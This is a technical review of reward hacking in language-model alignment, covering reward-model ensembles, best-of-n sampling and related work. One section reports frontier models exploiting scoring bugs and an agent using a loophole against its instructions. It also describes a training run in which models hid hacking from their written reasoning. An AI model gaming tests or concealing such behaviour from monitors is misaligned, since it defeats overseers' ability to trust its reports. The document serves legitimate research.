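# Chirag Nagpal and colleagues at Google on reward hacking, best-of-n sampling and reward-model reliability

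## What do Nagpal and colleagues mean by reward hacking, and what do other laboratories mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of turning a language model that predicts text into one that answers people helpfully. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The score is only an estimate of what people want, based on a finite number of comparisons. When developers optimise hard against this score, the top-scoring answers are disproportionately ones that it overrates. The score then rises without a matching rise in the true reward, which is the quality that people wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation.

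Between 2023 and 2025, a group at Google Research and Google DeepMind, including Chirag Nagpal, wrote several papers on reward hacking, which they treat as a problem of statistical error. Since about 2025, researchers at several laboratories have used the same term for language models that cheat on tests, sometimes while writing in their reasoning that they are cheating. The two meanings overlap, but less than a reader might expect from the shared name.

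### From preference pairs to an aligned model

RLHF starts from a reference model, a pretrained language model that developers have usually fine-tuned on example answers. Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model $r(x,y)$, typically another language model with a single number as its output, on the assumption that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

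$$P(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher than the other's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. Training fits the function $r$ to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, and both rewards belong to the same prompt. Add any amount $C(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$, and the amount cancels:

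$$\big(r(x,y_2)+C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_1)+C(x)\big) = r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)$$

The data therefore cannot determine $C(x)$, so if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, you can't tell which is better. This doesn't affect ordinary RLHF, which only compares answers to the same prompt. It does cause problems when researchers take the median score of several reward models, because each model has its own arbitrary constants. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. It also matters when researchers apply a non-linear function to the score, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) do in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, because the choice of $C(x)$ changes where the scores fall on the function's curve.

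The last step is the optimisation. Developers look for an aligned model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the aligned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, want the divergence to be small because a low value suggests that the aligned model has kept the reference model's abilities, and because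 a tight estimate of it lets one guarantee this.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

$\pi^*$ is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The constant $C(x)$ also cancels in $\pi^*$, because it multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$. Actual training only approximates this solution.

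Best-of-n sampling achieves a similar result without training the language model. It draws $n$ answers to the prompt from the reference model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. With $n=1$, this is the same as sampling from the reference model. Increasing $n$ raises the expected reward, but it takes more computation and moves the output distribution further from the reference model.

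The exact solution also shows where reward hacking comes from. If the learned reward is the true reward plus an error, $r = r^* + e$, then the weight on each answer is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r^*/\beta}\, e^{e/\beta}$, so optimisation amplifies the error exactly as strongly as the quality. At $\beta = 1$, overrating an answer by 2 multiplies its probability relative to an equally good answer with no error by about 7. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 55.

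### The group and its papers

Nagpal came to this research from medical statistics, with a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University from 2018 to 2023 in survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as a death when many records stop before the event happens. According to Nagpal's curriculum vitae, Nagpal joined Google Research in spring 2023 and moved in spring 2025 to Meta, where the work has included leading safety training for Llama 4.

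Different people led the papers. The earliest two listed in ML Anthology, a bibliographic index, are workshop papers from the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Jacob Eisenstein led one, on reward models that agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere, and Zihao Wang led the other, on combining rewards. A longer paper followed each. *Helping or Herding?*, on whether groups of reward models prevent reward hacking, appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024 and lists Eisenstein, Nagpal, Alekh Agarwal and Jonathan Berant as core contributors. Wang's paper on transforming rewards, which came out of an internship at Google DeepMind, appeared at ICML 2024 with Nagpal as second author.

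Ahmad Beirami led the theoretical paper on best-of-n sampling, which first circulated in January 2024 and appeared at ICML in 2025. Nagpal is sixth of its seven authors, but everyone after Beirami is listed alphabetically, so his position is not evidence of what he contributed. Three more papers came out in 2025. Amrith Setlur led one on automated scoring of the steps in a model's reasoning (ICLR, Nagpal second author). Adam Fisch led one on distilling reward models into language models (TMLR, Nagpal sixth of eight). Ananth Balashankar led InfAlign, on alignment that accounts for how a system will choose its answers in use (ICML, Nagpal eighth of twelve).

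Eisenstein and Berant co-wrote all six full papers, so if the group has a centre, it is those two as much as Nagpal. Nagpal's only solo work in this area is an unpublished 2025 monograph, *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, which connects preference models to survival analysis.

### Reward hacking as error that optimisation uncovers

Eisenstein and colleagues describe two problems that occur together. First, the language model can earn a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors, which they call a semi-adversarial dynamic. Second, the reward model learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, while alignment keeps changing the kind of answer it has to score. The further the answers move from the ones that annotators saw, the less the comparisons constrain the scores. Wang and colleagues similarly say that the aligned model ends up optimising the reward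 model outside the range where the reward model is valid.

The hacks that the group reports are mundane, and nobody would call them cheating. Summaries get longer and longer, or an assistant puts answers into a formulaic list whether or not a list suits the question. Each hack is a feature that tended to accompany preferred answers, or that the reward model happened to overrate, taken so far that it no longer helps.

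The account also doesn't require a language model with any purpose of its own. Best-of-n sampling leaves the reference model unchanged and only filters its outputs, yet it is still open to reward hacking, because the filter will pass an overrated answer whenever one turns up in the sample. I find this the clearest test of what the group means by the term, since the fault lies in the score.

On this view, the KL penalty is a partial defence. It keeps the aligned model near the reference model, but as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the response pairs that annotators compared usually came from some other model, so staying near the reference model does not ensure that the reward model is accurate. The penalty also discourages all drift, including the real improvements developers want.

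### Measuring the damage against a "gold" reward

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which ICML published in 2023. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, optimised a language model against each one, and measured how the gold score changed.

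It rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for coefficients fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

For best-of-n sampling, the first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to the reference model's level at $d = a/b$. Since divergence is $d^2$, the gain disappears at four times the divergence that gives the best result. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested its predictions at $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it performed better to begin with, but it over-optimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty acted only as early stopping, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with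 or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

Why should the score fall, rather than level off? Gao and colleagues have a neat argument here. Suppose the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high learned reward would then select partly for noise, and the results would disappoint, but the expected true reward would go on rising in a straight line, with slope

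$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Noise of that kind cannot cause a fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, the explanation the Google group later built on.

Their experiments left one relationship untidy, the dependence on the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now filled it in. They model answers as having independent normal rewards with standard deviation $s$, and prove that no method using $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget $K$ can gain more than roughly

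$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. There are two ceilings here. The first comes from drift: a procedure that stays within $K$ of one that ignores reward can gain at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from data. Comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside them, so the gain cannot exceed that of the best answer among those compared, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of a logarithm. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$ and stop there.

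This law is discouraging for anyone hoping to solve reward hacking with more labels. If data is the binding limit, and setting $p$ aside, doubling the gain that 10,000 comparisons allow would take $10^{16}$ comparisons. The law explains between 97% and 99% of the variance in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, learned reward models of up to 4 billion, and as many as 300,000 comparisons. But the gold reward also comes from a model, so these experiments measure how well one network recovers another network's judgements.

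Gao and colleagues acknowledged that such a set-up leaves out the gap between labels and intentions, as when an annotator picks an answer that only looks right. It also leaves out what they call adversarial Goodhart, in which the language model actively manipulates the reward. They judged their own models too weak to do this, but cautioned that the scaling laws might break down once models were strong enough.

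### Models that game the test

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes behaviour much closer to that second case. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found models exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the set-up of a task instead of solving the problem. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies and showed that they could tell what users wanted. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay that collects such cases, cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 model did this in between 1% and 2% of all task attempts. The essay contrasts these cases with older ones, in which a system found a high-scoring trick through random exploration. It also notes that nearly all of its examples come from models trained with extensive reinforcement learning, and that most of the public evidence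 concerns programming.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* uses the term in the same way, for exploits in coding tasks that a second model can often catch by reading the first model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts a case from that study in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole despite instructions not to, which is hard to compare with writing an overlong summary.

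The most useful attempt to sort out the vocabulary is a March 2026 forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. It separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", where training reinforces behaviour that the reward function scores highly but the developers did not want, from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task given to it in words. Exploitation is defined by reference to the reward that trained the model, but an observer can identify task gaming in a finished model without knowing how it was trained. Flattery that a model learned because a preference model rewarded it is exploitation without task gaming. Models have also learned task gaming from training on documents about reward hacking, with no faulty reward involved.

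The Google group's papers are wholly about exploitation, while METR's tests fall on the other side of the distinction. METR acknowledged in a footnote, quoted in a comment under *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's evaluations. METR takes cheating there as evidence that training rewarded cheating on similar tasks. The post's author replies that this is one of several plausible causes, since sound training might also instil a persistence that leads to cheating. I think the author is right that we can't tell these causes apart from behaviour alone; we would have to look at the training.

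The two meanings overlap in some studies. The post gives Anthropic's November 2025 paper on emergent misalignment as an example. Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow setting into others. The cheating in that paper was on coding tasks, and the training reward had reinforced it.

Google supplied another such case in October 2026 with its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers specification gaming and cheating in its alignment assessment. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's analysis of a small training run, outside any production model, in which training pressure acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to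 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention hacking less, though not that it caused the extra hacking.

Under the Google group's definition, this is a familiar kind of over-optimisation. The measure was the absence of suspicious words and the true goal was honest work, but only the measure improved. The case is more alarming because the hidden behaviour was itself task gaming, but the mechanism is the same.

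### What each account leaves out

Reward hacking involves a gap between a score and what it was intended to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, this condition is so strict that any non-trivial pair of rewards meeting it must rank all policies identically. Almost any learned reward is therefore hackable in principle, so the interesting questions are how much hacking occurs and how soon. Aouad and colleagues use "over-optimisation" only for the stretch where true reward falls, whereas the Google group's broader sense also covers cases where the score rises but true reward doesn't change.

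The statistical account explains little about a grader with a bug, because a test script is not estimated from a sample of preferences and has no training distribution to drift away from. The account also doesn't address whether a model can represent the difference between passing and succeeding, which matters a lot if the model chooses its strategy partly on that basis. Finally, it has the same limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledged in their own work. If annotators prefer a persuasive wrong answer, a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly has no statistical error.

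Describing reward hacking as gaming or cheating has the opposite weakness, because it captures dramatic cases but misses slow drift in length, format or tone. With such drift, no single answer breaks a rule, and a reader notices the change only by comparing hundreds of answers.

Each account of reward hacking suggests a different remedy. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team starts from the possibility that an overseer will miss the hack. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a training method that removes the incentive for hacks spread over several steps, even ones the overseer could not detect, while still rewarding long plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee. Eisenstein, Nagpal and their co-authors started instead from differences between reward models. If a high score for a bad answer is partly an accident of how one reward model turned out in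 training, other reward models may not share the error, and averaging the models' scores should lower the answer's score. Averaging would not help with a faulty test script, which returns the same wrong result every time it runs.

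## Does combining several reward models prevent reward hacking?

Averaging reward models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and Gleave and Irving (2022) found signs that they might not. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, they fine-tuned groups of reward models from a single pretrained language model, giving each one a newly randomised final layer and its own resampling of the preference data. They hoped that disagreement within a group would point to the comparisons it got wrong, but the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons annotators should label next worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretraining had made the models too alike.

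The same doubt applies to an early check by Bai and colleagues in 2022. They trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, optimised a language model against one, and used the other to measure the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model drifted. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap may understate the hacking, since both reward models came from the same pretraining data. In their own experiments, they varied the pretraining.

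### Equally accurate models that choose different answers

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of web text the model trains on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

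Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a digital assistant. The third task was to summarise news articles accurately, and its reward model judged whether the article supported the summary.

The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and the preferred assistant reply 69.2% of the time (standard deviation 0.6 points).

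When two reward models from different pretrainings each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose the same one only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on the task and model size. Models that shared a pretraining agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 6%. D'Amour and colleagues, a group that included Eisenstein, had named this problem underspecification in 2022. Training reliably produces models that do well on familiar data, but their behaviour on new kinds of data depends on accidents such as the seed.

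Disagreement among reward models also shows how much of a measured gain is real. At 3 billion parameters, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88, as scored by the reward model that chose them. Reward models with the same pretraining seed gave those summaries 2.63, and reward models with other pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the pretraining seed changed. At 220 million parameters the loss was about a fifth, so larger models did not fix the problem.

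Optimisation increases the disagreement between reward models. The group's 2023 workshop paper, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, had already reported that best-of-n sampling favours answers on which reward models are more likely to disagree. In the longer paper, reward models' rankings of answers increasingly diverged as RLHF went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

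### What ensembles gain

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a pretrain ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while the members of a finetune ensemble shared one pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Each model's training loss included the penalty that makes scores comparable across models:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)+\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2\Big]$$

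Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\eta$ was 0.01 for the two preference tasks. A plain average of the scores would work without the penalty, because the average of five arbitrary constants is also a constant.

They tried four ways of combining the scores: the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum. The last two are more cautious because they lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. The choice made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The table gives win rates over the reference model for the best of 64 Reddit summaries. Scores were combined using the mean, and a larger T5 reward model with 11 billion parameters was the judge.

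| Size of each reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining made the benefit of an ensemble roughly twice as large or more, but the size of the reward model mattered more. Five 770-million-parameter models did no better on this task than one 3-billion-parameter model, even though they have more parameters in total. On the assistant task they did slightly better, with 79.2% against 77.9%, so ensembles are not always a poor substitute for a bigger reward model.

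Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further than best-of-n sampling, and ensembles gave more protection with reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 for a finetune ensemble, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 for a pretrain ensemble. Scores for pretrain ensembles fell like this only at the smallest size.

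The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2, a general-purpose Google language model, to compare answers. PaLM-2 also preferred the results of ensembles to those of single models. But after reinforcement learning, it detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge had, which suggests that the table makes the results look somewhat better than they were.

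### Five hacks that survive

Win rates don't measure how the answers have changed, so Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways the aligned models' writing differed from both the reference model's and the preference data. They found five, and averaging over a pretrain ensemble prevented none of them.

- The assistant put about half of its answers into a list format. In the preference data, about 8% of answers had that format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them.
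- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for accuracy became much shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, which removes claims that could turn out to be false.

The hacks do not all have the same origin. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation made these preferences extreme. The labels showed no preference for lists, yet three of the five reward models, when used alone, led the assistant to write about 50% of its responses as lists, and so did the ensemble.

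To explain why independently pretrained reward models make the same mistake, Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. If annotators compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and slightly preferred the longer ones, five reward models might learn slightly different weights for length, but all five would score an 80-word summary highly. They would agree because they had all extrapolated the same preference, even though no annotator had judged a summary that long.

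Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this in a formula. If $J$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. At a correlation of 0.65, it cuts the variance only to 72%, and adding more models could never bring it below 65%. Disagreement among the models doesn't help to find the error they share. If an answer's true quality were lower by some amount and every model's error were higher by the same amount, all the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a shared error cannot be detected from scores alone, without outside evidence of quality or extra assumptions.

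### A more hopeful result, and why it differs

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), two months before *Helping or Herding?*, that cautious ensembles practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. They used Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, and in some experiments flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained five smaller reward models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

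In their main best-of-n experiment, which used reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, two rules for combining the five scores prevented any fall in the gold score. One took the lowest score, and the other subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean. Plain averaging still over-optimised when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two rules also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

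Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, have since derived all of these rules from one expression for a cautious reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average runs over the plausible rewards for an answer, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The expression approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, so disagreement among the plausible rewards warrants more caution when the KL penalty is weaker.

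The studies probably reached different conclusions mainly because they judged answers against different standards. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so if it overrates lists, an assistant that writes only lists counts as improved. Their label noise was also random, so it did not push all five reward models towards the same feature, whereas human annotators can share a consistent preference for longer answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and examined the answers directly, which exposed errors that a gold score could have missed.

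The studies also optimised differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the reward and the KL divergence during a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty weight, and argue that a run measured partway may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its current divergence. With their finetune ensembles, the kind Coste and colleagues also used, this heavier optimisation often lowered the true reward, as estimated by the T5 judge.

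### Distilling reward models into a language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no separate reward models, so there are none to combine in an ensemble. It trains the language model directly on preference pairs. It treats $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ as the language model's implicit reward for an answer, and fits these rewards to the annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry model.

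Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show how DPO can go wrong. Preference data often contain only one judgement per pair, so the preferred answer has won every time. The Bradley-Terry model can always fit that judgement better by widening the gap between the two answers' rewards, and DPO widens it by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it doesn't keep the preferred answer likely.

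Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a probability of 1%. If training lowers the preferred answer to 0.01% and the rejected one to a trillionth of a percent, the loss at $\beta=1$ is almost zero. But the language model now produces something else 99.99% of the time, which may be nonsense that no annotator ever saw. The parameter $\beta$ can slow the move towards such a solution, but it cannot change the final result. In a simplified model that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues prove that probability moves from the preferred answer towards repetitions of whichever word most distinguishes it from the rejected one.

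Their remedy is to train an explicit reward model first and then make the language model's implicit rewards match it. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss is

$$\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The reward model's scores are finite, so the language model is now trained to match a finite gap, and overshooting it increases the loss. If the training pairs cover all possible answers, minimising this loss gives the exact solution of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Developers can also compute all the scores in advance, which keeps training almost as simple as DPO.

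Distillation copies the reward model's errors too. Fisch and colleagues therefore extend it to a set $S$ of plausible reward models, and look for the language model whose worst result across the set is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r_i\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

They call this pessimism. The size of $S$ matters, because a small set may contain no good reward model, while in a very large one every change will score worse under at least one reward model, so the language model will stay where it started. In practice they train the language model to match whichever member of the set it already fits best, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model.

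To test the method, Fisch and colleagues planted a length bias in the Reddit summarisation data. An "oracle" reward model relabelled every pair and preferred the longer summary in 61% of them. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. They trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets where the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time.

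When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every version of distillation beat DPO and a more robust variant called IPO, and the ensemble version generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding the pessimistic penalty to DPO without distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

The ensemble seems to have worked because its members had opposite biases. When the training data favoured short summaries, the language model often ended up matching a reward model that favoured long ones. Another ensemble, made of checkpoints from a single training run, brought no improvement. Combining models with opposite biases is promising when the bias to guard against is known, but it would not have helped with the unexpected preference for lists. On assistant data without a planted bias, the advantage was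 small, with the ensemble method beating the reference model 65.8% of the time, against 64.2% for DPO.

### Ensembles on newer models

Recent experiments mostly support the conclusion of *Helping or Herding?*. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) combined evaluators from four model families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral), not just evaluators with different seeds. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how confidently the evaluators answered "yes" when asked if its solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the language model had found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. The same collapse had occurred with a single evaluator.

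These evaluators were prompted language models, and none had been trained on preference pairs, so the case is not quite the same as combining reward models. It does show that models from different developers can share errors. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, and this is the kind of outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires.

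Afrin and Shihab also ran their own small test with five reward models and 32 candidate solutions per mathematics problem. Averaging the five models' scores overstated quality less than using single models did, and raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat averaging. The language model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

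Other researchers have tried to get the benefit of an ensemble without running several models. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies parts of a single network into eight "experts", trains them together on preference data, and merges them back into an ordinary reward model. With a language model of 1.1 billion parameters, the versions that used more experts generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or ensembles of four seeds, but the gold score still declined after its peak. The single reward model in this comparison was also very weak, choosing the preferred assistant reply only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance.

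### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Eisenstein and colleagues ended by calling for uncertainty estimates that explicitly represent how far an answer is from the preference data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) had already described a network whose uncertainty about an input grows with the input's distance from the training examples, measured in the network's internal representation. With this kind of estimate, an 80-word summary would count as uncertain even if every reward model gave it a high score.

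Much later work still relies on disagreement between reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), for instance, uses the standard deviation of several reward models' scores to detect unfamiliar answers. This method would miss any answer that all the models overrate. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) suggests that disagreement is not equivalent to distance from the reward model's training data. In its experiments with DPO, increasing $\beta$ brought answers closer to that data but raised the ensemble's uncertainty. However, it measured distance crudely, by comparing each answer with the average of a small sample of training examples.

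Some methods do measure distance, but not always from the right point. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that hacked answers are outliers in their reward model's internal representation, and they added a training penalty for such outliers. But they measure distance from the reference model's answers, so their penalty resembles a KL penalty computed in that representation and has the same limitation.

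*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) comes closer to what Eisenstein and colleagues asked for. It uses a language model trained on the preference data to check whether an answer contains words that the data do not support at that position in the text. Such answers became more common as training progressed, and the reward model's accuracy on pairs of them dropped to 58.1%, not far above chance.

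The broadest comparison is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, which tested several kinds of uncertainty estimate on reward models built from the Qwen3 family. One of them puts a Bayesian linear layer on top of a language model. If $z$ is the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer, the uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top$$

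The sum runs over the training pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the uncertainty before any data. The estimate is low in directions where the training pairs differed a lot and high in directions they barely covered, so it measures distance from the preference data in roughly the sense that Eisenstein and colleagues wanted. The Bayesian layer scored best in most settings, though an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. *RewardUQ* tested these estimates only on fixed preference data, without any reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the Bayesian layer would have assigned high uncertainty to the list-writing assistant's answers before half of them were lists.

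## What does picking the best of n answers gain, and how far does it move the model?

Researchers usually compare alignment methods by plotting the reward each one gains against its KL divergence from the reference model. For best-of-n sampling, they had long calculated the divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula gives only an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. They also worked out how often best-of-n beats the reference model, judged by reward-model scores. Higher scores don't establish that the answers are really better, which other researchers have since studied.

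### The probability of each answer

We can arrange all possible answers to a prompt along a line from 0 to 1, from worst to best, and give each one a stretch as long as its probability under the reference model. Sampling an answer is then the same as drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and returning the answer whose stretch contains it. Best-of-n draws $n$ of these numbers and returns the answer whose stretch contains the largest.

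The largest number is below $v$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $v^n$. An answer whose stretch runs from $a$ to $b$ therefore has probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=b^n-a^n$$

Here $b$ is the chance that the reference model's answer scores no higher than $y$, and $a$ is the chance that it scores lower. The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same reward.

If a prompt has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, best-of-4 returns the worse one only when all four draws produce it. Its probability therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/16.

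### How far the output moves

The largest of $n$ uniform numbers has density $nv^{n-1}$, and its KL divergence from a single uniform number is

$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\big(nv^{n-1}\big)\,dv=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

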